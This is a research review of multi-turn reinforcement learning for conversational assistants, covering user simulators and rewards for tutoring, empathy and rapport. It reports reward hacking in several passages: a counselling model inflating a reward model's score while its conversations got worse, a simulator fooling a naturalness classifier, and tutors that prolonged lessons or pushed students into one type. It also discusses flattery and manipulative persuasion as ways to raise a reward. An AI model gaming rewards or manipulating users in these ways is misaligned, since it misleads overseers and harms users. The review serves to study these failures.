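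A tutor who withholds an answer makes the current reply less helpful so that the student will learn more. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, designed a reward for this. A small language model plays the student, and the researchers measure how often it can solve a problem before the lesson. The tutor then teaches it a similar problem in a dialogue of up to 22 turns. Afterwards the student tries the first problem again, and it can read its own messages from the lesson but not the tutor's. If the student's success rate rises, the reward is based on the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

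$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 40% to 70% is therefore a gain of 0.5.

This reward did not, by itself, stop tutors from giving answers away. The full method also penalises any lesson in which the tutor says something false or hands over the solution. A 4B tutor gave away the solution in 61% of lessons without these penalties and 31% with them, yet the student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 respectively. Because the reward covered the whole conversation, it could count a delayed benefit from withholding the solution, but this simulated student hardly benefited. Human students might benefit more, so the incentive to withhold depends on how realistic the simulated user is. The comparison used one training run for each version.

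With both conditions in place, training changed how a 27B tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Neither move was part of the reward, but both lead the student to write out reasoning that the student can use in the test. This is evidence that training on a reward given at the end of a conversation can make a model use helpful moves earlier in it.

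The tutor also stopped assigning independent work (0% of its moves after training). Teachers use such assignments to withdraw support gradually over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one problem, so the reward did not include the benefit on later ones. Affirmations stayed rare, at 1.7% before training and 2.0% after. Macina and colleagues say their reward gives no incentive for rapport or encouragement.

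### Foresight or better recovery

A model that gets better results over a whole conversation may have learned to plan its early turns, or it may only have become better at repairing mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in agents that write code, use software tools, query databases and play a navigation game called FrozenLake.

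The researchers put the original and trained versions of a model in the same situations and scored the next action of each. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it did better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of game situations. After these mistakes, the trained version completed 38.5% of the coding tasks and 51.3% of the games, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the original.

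Its advantage also depended on having enough turns. The table shows how often a 4B model succeeded at least once in eight attempts:

| Share of the maximum turns allowed | Coding, original (%) | Coding, trained (%) | Game, original (%) | Game, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| 50% | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 | 55.1 |
| 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 72.4 |

The game results are stronger evidence against foresight than the coding results. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each move in the game, assuming perfect play afterwards, so a move that prepared for later ones would have scored well. In coding, they scored each step by how many tests the program passed at that point, which could undervalue preparation. But even in the game, the best move for a perfect player may not be the best one for a model that makes mistakes.

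A generous turn limit may make a model less careful early on, because mistakes matter less when it can try again. Zhu and colleagues also trained models with varying limits and told them how many turns remained. At a quarter of the usual limit, these models scored 7.5 points higher on average than models trained the standard way.

All these agents interacted with programs rather than people. An early mistake may do more harm in a conversation, because an impatient user may leave before the model can repair it. The results from conversations also leave it unclear whether the models got better at recovering from mistakes or at planning ahead. REFUEL's gains came after the first turn. Better recovery would explain this, but so would better planning, since a first reply that prepares for later ones may not look better on its own.

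CollabLLM provides better evidence of foresight, because its training changed when the model asks questions. On a test outside its training tasks, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also answered only 72% of clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original. It had learned to ask when asking was useful, but also to ask more often in general.

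A more direct test would have the trained model write the first two replies and the original model write the rest, then reverse the order. If the trained model's opening led to better results even when the original model finished the conversation, the opening would have some strategic value. If most of the gain came from the trained model's later replies, recovery would be the more likely explanation. The opening might also help only when the trained model continues, because the original model may not be able to use the answer to a good question.

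### Where rapport could earn reward

All of these methods can create an incentive to influence a user who responds to the model, but most of their rewards do not measure how the user feels about the model. The reward in *EIBench* comes much closer to measuring this. Its simulator updates the user's emotional and relational state after each reply, and the final state determines the reward. During training, the model also earns reward for replies that make the user less upset or more willing to engage.

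In the task-based experiments, rapport can raise the score only indirectly, for example by improving the result. In the teaching experiment by Shani and colleagues, the judge could also reward some signs of rapport directly, because its instructions mentioned enthusiasm and students' comfort.

Rapport can often do little to improve the result when the user is simulated. CollabLLM's simulated user is instructed to avoid small talk, and the student in the tutoring study has no moods that encouragement could improve. A reassuring remark would not raise a medical assistant's reward if its simulated patient reported every symptom anyway. Penalties for length can even make friendliness reduce the reward. In CollabLLM's coding and maths tasks, a friendly sentence of 20 tokens lowers it by 0.01 points, unless the conversation has already reached the maximum penalty.

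The horizon also ends with the conversation, so a reply gets no credit for making the next visit go better. Just as the tutor stopped assigning independent work, a model might lose a habit that builds trust between visits if that habit lowers the reward for the current one. Researchers could test this by training a tutor over several lessons with a student who remembers them and is tested only at the end. If the tutor started assigning independent work again, the longer horizon would be the likely reason. Researchers could also look for changes in encouragement. But each score would require several complete conversations, which would make it even harder to work out which replies had helped.

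## Simulated users as training partners

Multi-turn training needs a partner who can react to the model, because a stored conversation can't show what the user would have written after a different reply. Real people could do this, but they are slow. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) report that participants took a median of 78 seconds to write each message. Detecting a difference between 52% and 50% success takes roughly 10,000 conversations, and at five user messages each, those would require more than 1,000 hours of typing alone. The participants would also have to put up with a half-trained model. Developers therefore mostly train with simulated users.

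### Two ways to simulate a user

Developers usually simulate users by giving a goal to a language model trained as an assistant and telling it to role-play the user. This requires no human data, but the model keeps many of an assistant's habits, so it writes clear, cooperative and well-organised messages.

The other method is to fine-tune a model on what real users wrote. The loss counts the user's messages and skips the assistant's, which reverses the masking used to train assistants. Each training conversation ends with a special marker, so the simulator also learns when users end a conversation. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 268,636 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Another model first summarised what each user wanted. During assistant training, the simulator receives such a summary, and the assistant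 has to work out the goal from the conversation.

Role-playing models and fine-tuned simulators behave differently. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that real users revealed an average of 56% of their request in their first message, while two role-playing models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed 70 to 77%. Suh and colleagues found that role-playing models almost never ended a conversation, whereas their own fine-tuned simulator usually stopped where the real user had.

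### How the partner's habits decide what pays

Suppose an assistant succeeds 70% of the time if it answers at once, and 90% of the time if it first asks three questions. With a simulated user who never leaves, asking is the better strategy. If one in ten real users gives up at each question, only 73% will remain after three, and asking will succeed about 66% of the time. Training with the patient simulator would teach the assistant to ask the questions, which would make it less successful with real users than answering at once.

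A simulated user may also be too easy to influence. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) describes earlier work on training teachers, in which the simulated student could easily be persuaded to switch to a learning style that was easier to teach. The teacher could raise its reward this way without teaching better. The paper also reports that models playing depressed patients often become cheerful after only a few turns. A counsellor trained with such a patient could learn to treat depression with just a little reassurance.

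*MIMESIS* shows how much the choice of partner can change an agent's measured success. On the customer service tasks of τ-bench, the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users and in 82.4 to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. With two small Qwen models not specially trained as users, its success rate was 15 to 16 percentage points lower than with real users. Simulators built for the purpose came closer, within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

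### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested how these differences affect training. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- **Plain role-play:** the model received a goal and instructions to act as a user.
- **Role-play with a real opening:** the first message came from a real user, and the model wrote the rest.
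- **Role-play with personas:** the instructions also included a randomly chosen trait, such as impatience.
- **Fine-tuned:** the model had learned from real users' messages. These conversations also opened with a real message.

Each training conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two other models then scored the assistant's replies from 0 to 10, given the whole conversation and the user's goal. The average of the two scores was the reward for the whole conversation in group-relative training.

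The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each turn. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the assistant trained by plain role-play. The role-play assistant won 50.6% against the untrained one (46.5 to 54.9), which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

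Participants often described the fine-tuned simulator's assistant as personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or literary. They liked the role-play assistant's thoroughness but often called its responses stiff and full of bullet points.

The study provides limited evidence about strategy because it measures how good each reply was at that point in the conversation, not where each assistant would have taken the conversation by itself. The conversation continued from whichever reply the participant chose, so both assistants shared the same history, and either could use groundwork the other had laid for a later answer. Participants also compared only the plain version of role-play, which lacked the real opening messages, so some of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage may come from those openings.

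WildBench helps separate the two. It contains 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the final reply, and model judges check that reply against a list of requirements.

| Assistant trained with | Wins against the untrained assistant (%) | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 51.1 |
| Plain role-play | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9 | 56.6 |
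| Role-play with personas | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4 | 61.5 |

Real openings and personas both helped, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the persona version 58.5% of the time. Its lead over the assistant trained with plain role-play was largest in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements, and the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. The ranking was the same when Suh and colleagues started from a smaller assistant with 1.5 billion parameters.

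A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. Those trained with newer role-playing models of 14 and 32 billion parameters won 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, not significantly different from the 61.3% for the original persona version, perhaps because a stronger model can write more fluently without writing more like a user.

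The researchers also tested each assistant with every simulator. The last row below shows results for a second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on a later set of conversations and was not used to train the assistants. Scores use the same rubric as the training reward, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
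|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained by plain role-play nearly matches the best one when tested with its own training partner, but falls almost ten points behind with the second fine-tuned simulator. Testing it only with its training partner would have missed this weakness.

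When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap also widened as conversations grew longer. Both assistants' scores fell, but they fell faster for the assistant trained by role-play with real openings than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. With the role-playing user, the gap stayed roughly constant. Suh and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as the conversation moves into situations the assistant never encountered in training. If so, training with an unrealistic partner does the most harm in the later turns, which a long-horizon objective is supposed to improve.

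An appendix compares these assistants with one given single-turn training on real WildChat conversations. On WildBench, the single-turn assistant beat every assistant trained with role-playing simulators, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3%. WildBench suits single-turn training because both involve one reply to a fixed history. But in live conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-turn one.

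A longer horizon can therefore be worse than a short one if the simulated user is unrealistic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, since single-turn training also differed by using real histories throughout. The human participants did not try the single-turn assistant. CollabLLM also trained with a prompted user and still raised participants' satisfaction, so role-play does not always fail with people.

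### Learned simulators with coaching notes

*MIMESIS* first trained a user simulator on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for showing 13 common kinds of difficult behaviour at suitable moments, such as gradually changing what it asks for or failing to answer a clarifying question. On a test of how closely simulated behaviour matches that of real users, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. It gained most in matching how users release information and pace a conversation.

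The researchers froze this simulator and trained an agent with it. They also used the simulator's private thoughts to write coaching notes:

1. The agent replies, and the simulator produces a thought and its next message.
2. A coach model reads both and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better.
3. A copy of the agent reads the note and calculates how likely each token of the original reply now seems.
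4. Training strengthens each token more if the note made it seem more likely.

If $p_c$ is a token's probability with the note and $p$ its probability without it, then at the simplest setting of the method the token's weight is

$$g = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p}$$

A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67, and one whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 gets 0.33. The agent never has access to the notes when it talks to users.

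These notes let the user's reaction affect training in a second way, beyond the reward for completing the task. A note might record that a successful answer left the user feeling rushed. However, a model generates the thoughts behind the notes, so an agent could learn to cater to feelings that real users don't have.

The researchers tested the agents in eight environments with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. The average score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.54 with *MIMESIS*, and 31.09 with the coaching notes added. Each step improved the score with all nine simulators. This transfer to other simulators is encouraging because Suh and colleagues' cross-simulator results agreed with their human comparisons, though they compared only three assistants, all on writing tasks.

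### Training with users who leave things out

If realistic users leave things out, training with such users should prepare an agent for them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Not Every User Says It All*, using agents for retail support and travel booking. They made "weak" users by replacing random sentences in the simulated user's messages with the word "inaudible" before the agent read them. The simulated user kept the same information and goals, and was not told that anything was missing.

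The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent. The weak user lost about 40% of its sentences.

| Agent's training | Retail, full messages (%) | Retail, weak user (%) | Booking, full messages (%) | Booking, weak user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Full messages | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Weak user | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with weak users did not make the agent better at serving them. Milder masking, mixtures of users and a gradual increase in difficulty also gave no gain beyond the variation between runs. Telling the agent that messages might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a masked message, but barely changed its success. In one check, the agent marked as missing about half of the details it had already received.

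Part of the difficulty seems to be credit assignment, since standard group-relative training gives every turn of a conversation the same credit. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and what it had tried. Training could then compare turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. On the booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained and tested with weak users succeeded 76.8% of the time with this method and 72.0% with standard training. Agents may therefore learn little from realistic difficulties unless training can identify which replies handled them well.

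These weak users also differ from guarded people, who may say more to someone they trust. Random masking removes the same share of sentences however the agent behaves, so the agent can ask again but cannot get a fuller answer by building rapport.

### Consistent, natural and willing to leave

Other researchers have tried to correct specific faults in simulated users. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make them more consistent, rewarding messages that a model judged to fit the simulated person's description. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, and the improvement held in conversations of up to 60 turns.

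A consistent simulated patient won't recover after one kind remark, so training with one should remove the reward for superficial reassurance. But the researchers acknowledge that their method may also penalise reasonable changes of mind. A patient described as distrusting counsellors could look inconsistent if they slowly came to trust one. A simulator for rapport would have to resist sudden changes while allowing gradual ones.

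*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a better description of the user. A model uses a draft profile to re-enact a real Chinese conversation, compares the result with the original and revises the profile, repeating the process several times. Reinforcement learning then rewards messages that sound human, fit the profile and follow from the conversation. The simulated user cannot leave during this training, because conversations end only at a limit on turns or length.

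Naturalness is harder to reward. Gul and colleagues trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 to convey its whole request while writing like a real user. At first, a fixed classifier judged whether the messages looked real. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had learned to pass as real by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The researchers then retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that methods that had worked on earlier versions stopped working. Prompting a language model to judge naturalness gave worse results than leaving naturalness out of the reward.

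A conversation counted as valid if it met basic quality checks, conveyed at least 80% of the request, ended properly and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for real conversations and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best role-playing model. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator reached only 14.1%, even though training with it had produced an assistant that people preferred. Higher validity may therefore not always produce a better assistant.

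Training also gives UserLM-2.0 a small bonus for ending the conversation once it has conveyed its whole request, and a penalty for ending it sooner. This corrects a fault in fine-tuned simulators, which often stop too soon. But it also discourages the simulator from leaving early when the assistant is rude or tedious.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) model leaving more directly in *TRACER*. Their simulator learned from customer service conversations on a mobile app, in which customers either gave the merchant their contact details or dropped out. Before each message, the simulator writes a score for the customer's current interest. Training rewards it for matching the real customer's final interest and the path that led there, while allowing for differences in pace. If the real scores went 2, 2, 3, 4 and the simulated ones went 2, 3, 4, the paths count as matching, with a small penalty for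 the missing turn.

In the real conversations, 51.24% of customers gave their details. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter simulator did so in 50.5% of its conversations, and it predicted individual outcomes correctly 79.2% of the time. General-purpose models playing customers gave details in 5.8% to 79.7% of conversations. A version of the simulator that was only fine-tuned on real messages did so in 12.2%, so a simulator can learn to write like a customer without learning to make similar decisions.

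Chen and colleagues used the simulator to compare seven assistants and left training with it to future work. The assistants with the best-rated replies did not always persuade the most customers. The interest scores are a model's estimates from the transcripts, not the customers' own reports.

### What simulated users lack for rapport

**Memory between sessions.** *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to simulating a user with a history of earlier sessions. It simulates users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. The simulator receives a profile of a real user and summaries of that person's earlier sessions. But the summaries are fixed before the simulated session starts, and nothing in that session affects a later one.

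Zhu and colleagues also measured language style matching, an indirect sign of rapport based on how similarly two speakers use small words such as pronouns and prepositions. Real users scored 0.714 with the chatbot. Simulated users scored 0.699 after fine-tuning alone, and further training against a classifier that tried to spot them raised this to between 0.712 and 0.716. But a Llama model that only role-played the user also scored 0.716, and the role-playing models were unrealistically compliant. A score close to that of real users is therefore weak evidence that a simulator responds to rapport as people do.

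**Boredom.** A person may enjoy "I'm glad you came back" once and find it irritating by the tenth visit. A simulator can show this only if it has a record of the earlier greetings. Suh and colleagues' impatient persona is impatient from the start, whatever the assistant does. Their fine-tuned simulator learns when people end a conversation, but the end of a chat log looks the same whether the user was satisfied, bored or called away.

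A simulator can copy the words of someone who has grown fond of an assistant. But training would reward the assistant for building that fondness only if the fondness developed over several visits and changed what the simulated user did later. Otherwise, each simulated user would either be attached from the start or never become attached.

**The choice to return.** A simulator of one conversation does not need to decide whether to come back. A longer simulation would need a rule for what the user remembers and another for the chance of returning. Small errors in the second rule could matter a lot. If a user returns after each visit with probability $\rho$, the expected number of visits is

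$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The expected number of visits is 5 when the chance of return is $\rho = 0.80$ and about 5.6 when $\rho = 0.82$. If the simulator wrongly raised that chance by two percentage points after a certain kind of flattery, rewarding the assistant for visits would teach it to use that flattery.

Logs of real visits would help, but they don't directly show why people return. Frequent users may get warmer replies because they talk about more personal things. A simulator trained on their logs could learn that warmth brings people back, even if those people would have returned anyway. Randomly varying the assistant's manner with real users would provide better data.

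### Evidence that a strategy transfers to people

To show that a relationship strategy transfers from simulated users to people, researchers would first have to identify it in simulation. For example, an assistant might learn to ask on Tuesday about a worry the user mentioned on Monday. Researchers could then check whether the assistant does the same with people, and whether people respond as the simulated users did.

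The study by Suh and colleagues is a good model for isolating the simulator's effect, but a study of rapport would need to randomly assign each person to one assistant for several weeks, so that each person's history is with only that assistant. The assistants should include one trained on single turns and one trained with a simulator that forgets everything between sessions. Researchers could measure trust, how willing people are to explain their problems, how well later sessions go, and whether people return when no payment depends on it. Return visits alone would not be enough to show rapport, because an assistant can also bring people back by leaving their problems unsolved.

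Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 50% to 55%.

Swapping assistants partway through a study could show whether the relationship itself matters. Some people would keep the trained assistant throughout, while others would be switched without notice after the first week to the original assistant, which would have the same record of their earlier sessions. If the switched group's later sessions went better than those of people who had used the original assistant from the start, the first week would have produced a lasting benefit. Another group could start with the original assistant and an equally informative record, to separate the effect of trust from that of useful information in the record.

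Simulators could also predict such results in advance. Across 14 chatbots, failure rates with Zhu and colleagues' best simulator correlated at 0.82 with failure rates among real users. Researchers could make a similar comparison for trust or return visits, but they would have to repeat it after training, because the trained assistant may lead conversations into situations where the simulator no longer behaves like a person. Suh and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but acknowledge that the assistant might then fail to learn strategies that take longer to work.

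## Rewards for empathy and personal connection

In most of the experiments so far, rapport could raise a score only by improving something else, such as a diagnosis or a document. Developers can also reward rapport, or one component of it, directly, but they then have to score it numerically. Whether the user's later behaviour can change that score depends on how they calculate it.

### Scoring the user's reaction

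In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) based rewards on what people wrote back. They put more than 40 small dialogue models online and collected about 45,000 usable pairs of user messages and replies. To score sentiment, they used a program trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis would suit the user's response, then took a weighted sum of its predictions. Another score measured laughter. From 30 candidate measures, they kept eight that tended to be higher for replies people had upvoted.

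The model receives a higher reward when a user answers "I'm glad you came back" with a cheerful joke than when the user ignores the remark. The objective also counts later reactions, with a discount factor of 0.5.

Eighty people then chatted with the trained models. The two best versions drew more positive sentiment and laughter than the baseline, which had no reinforcement learning, but people rated them lower overall, at 12.2 and 11.3 against 16.0 on the sum of five seven-point scales. The gap was largest for diversity, because the trained models repeated themselves. These models were tiny by current standards, but the result came from real users and shows that a model can draw more laughter even when people like the conversation less.

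Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a simulated user with an emotion score from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3 plays this user, who has a persona, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator does three things:

1. It reasons about how the reply would make this person feel and writes down the person's thoughts.
2. It raises or lowers the emotion score.
3. It writes the next message to fit the new mood.

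The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100, so it covers the whole conversation of up to ten turns.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the simulator's own test from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The trained model praised users and explored their feelings much more, and still rarely gave advice.

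Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the score follows from written reasoning steps. Those steps make the score consistent, but they don't check it against a person's feelings. The main results come from the simulator and from model judges. The emotion score correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, though the correlation may weaken once a model is trained to raise the score.

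The researchers also built a more reserved user, who accepted the model's approach 33.1% of the time instead of 52.4% and revealed fewer feelings and needs. Training with this user lowered the best model's score from 79.2 to 66.4. Even in tests with reserved users, the model trained with open users scored higher, 59.6 to 44.7. The reserved user probably gave too little feedback for the model to learn what worked. This is a problem for training rapport, since rapport could make the most difference with guarded people.

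### Tracing a relationship back to single remarks

A final emotion score doesn't show which remark improved the user's mood. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, worked on this problem in role-play, where two characters with private goals negotiate, persuade or cooperate. GPT-4o scores each finished conversation on several dimensions, including how far a character achieved its goal, what happened to the relationship and how much the character learned. A model then rereads the conversation and gives each remark a share $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 of the score $G$:

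$$r_t = \alpha_t\, G$$

If the relationship score is 4 and a remark gets a share of 0.5, the remark's relationship label is 2. The shares don't have to add up to 1. The researchers rescale the labels for goal, relationship and knowledge and average them. They train a reward model to predict this average from the conversation up to that remark. They then train the role-playing model on these predictions, one reply at a time.

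The labels reflect what followed each remark in recorded conversations, but during the final training a reply's score does not depend on what the partner says next. The model has an incentive to write what usually strengthens a relationship, as it would with a far-sighted rater. Training led to a goal score of 7.81 out of 10 when the labelling model saw the whole conversation. When it saw only the conversation up to each remark, the score was 6.69, no better than the 6.76 from imitation.

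Rewarding the relationship alone produced a goal score of 7.24, against 7.21 for rewarding the goal alone. In these scenes, then, getting on with the other character served the goal about as well as pursuing it directly. Human raters confirmed that the full method did best, but saw a much smaller gain from adding the relationship and knowledge rewards:

| Training | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
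|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The human ratings concern goals, so they can't show whether people also saw a better relationship. Each character's goals are also private, and Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help win a negotiation. A high relationship score in this setting may reflect skilled persuasion as much as rapport that benefits both sides.

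### A reward for getting to know the user

Personal connection also involves learning who the other person is. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, added a reward for this to the teaching dialogues that Shani and colleagues had used, in which a simulated student prefers a certain way of learning. After each student message, a classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the student has the preference they really have. The teacher's bonus for the turn is the rise in that probability:

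$$b_t = p_{t+1} - p_t$$

Training adds this bonus to a score for the finished conversation. Both depend on what the student says, so the reward is based on more than the current reply.

Suppose the teacher's first question raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, where it stays. The bonuses then add up to 0.4, however long the lesson lasts. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the model at every turn for how far the probability was above chance. Under that rule, ten turns at 0.9 give a total reward of 4.0, and a longer lesson gives more. Models trained this way prolonged their conversations.

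A third version rewarded the classifier for being certain, whether or not it was right. The researchers call the result "controlling behavior", in which the teacher tries to make every student look like one type. In one example, a teacher insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories.

The researchers cite a theorem that a bonus for the rise makes the best policy easier to learn without changing it. The theorem holds only if the bonuses cancel out in the long run. In a lesson that ends after a few turns, the teacher keeps the total rise, so it is rewarded for drawing out the student's preference even if the lesson gets no better.

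In comparisons judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the teacher trained on the rise in probability beat ordinary multi-turn training 75% of the time for personalisation, but only 40% of the time for conversation quality. A version that used the logarithm of the probability beat ordinary training on both, at 74% and 57.5%. No people took part, and the simulated students had only two learning styles, so they were far easier to get to know than a person.

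### Varying the kind of support

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, studied a subtler kind of repetition than the one that hurt the 2020 chatbots. They sorted supportive remarks into ten moves, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. Human supporters repeated a move in their next turn 27% of the time, compared with 50 to 56% for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. Users were less willing to talk again when a model repeated its moves more (a correlation of −0.29), though other features of those conversations could explain the link.

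Their training method, MINT, rewards a reply for using a different mix of moves from the previous one. If $Q_k$ is the share of move $k$ in the new reply and $P_k$ its share in the last one, the novelty reward is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_k \ln \frac{Q_k}{P_k}$$

The reward is zero when a reply has the same mix of moves as the previous one. It is about 0.69 when a reply made up entirely of questions follows one split evenly between questions and advice. A smoothing term handles moves that are absent, and a cap of 5 prevents extreme values. MINT adds this reward to a quality score from a reward model trained on preferences between counselling replies.

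MINT's novelty reward depends only on earlier turns, and MINT trains the model on single turns in fixed conversations. This training therefore encourages variety but gives the model no incentive to influence where the conversation goes.

The table shows scores for two Qwen3 models. Empathy is scored from 1 to 5, and repetition is the chance that a move reappears in the next turn.

| Training | Empathy, 1.7B | Repetition, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Repetition, 4B |
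|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Quality reward only | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Quality and novelty (MINT) | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |

Zhan and colleagues report that MINT raised empathy by 25.3%, averaged over both models, and cut repetition by 26.3% on the 4B model. The smaller model repeated itself as much as before. Most of the empathy gain came from the quality reward, which raised empathy by about 23% on its own but made both models more repetitive. The novelty reward's main effect was to remove this added repetition.

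Rewarding variety within a single reply lowered the 4B model's empathy score to 3.49, below the untrained model's. The model used almost nine of the ten moves in each reply and talked about itself far more.

A model judge gave these empathy scores. It agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but it gave the human supporters only 2.90, lower than any of the models. The humans' replies averaged 21 words, against about 170 for MINT's, so the judge may favour longer replies. The models replied to existing transcripts rather than in live conversations.

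### Rising scores and worsening conversations

When a reward comes from another model's judgment, training can produce replies that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues reported a clear case in clinical counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). Using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps. They regularly tested it on MindEval, in which a counsellor talks with simulated patients for ten turns and a separate judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

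The reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last 50 steps. The score for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most from the peak, from 3.29 to 2.52. The score for the therapeutic relationship fell from 3.76 to 3.51.

The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When one person wrote that their irritation "kinda took over", the trained model replied with several paragraphs, including a bulleted list of techniques to try at a family brunch. A version trained with extra penalties only asked what that had looked like.

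Baldo and colleagues tested whether multi-turn training would prevent this, since the reward model would then have the model's earlier replies as input and could give a repeated "Okay" a lower score. They used a simulated patient and up to four replies per conversation, with the average score as the reward. A longer horizon can't help if the score for each turn is wrong, and MindEval again rose and then declined while the reward model's score kept climbing.

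Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that exposed the known tricks didn't help either, because the counselling model found mostly new ones. Training worked better when another model read samples every five steps and wrote penalties for bad habits as they spread. The MindEval score then peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the last 50 steps. Scores from three judge models showed the same pattern, but no human patients or raters checked it.

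### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Even a perfectly measured reward could track the wrong kind of rapport. The best evidence on this comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, growing self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Adding or subtracting this direction made the model more or less relationship-seeking, and participants couldn't easily change this through conversation.

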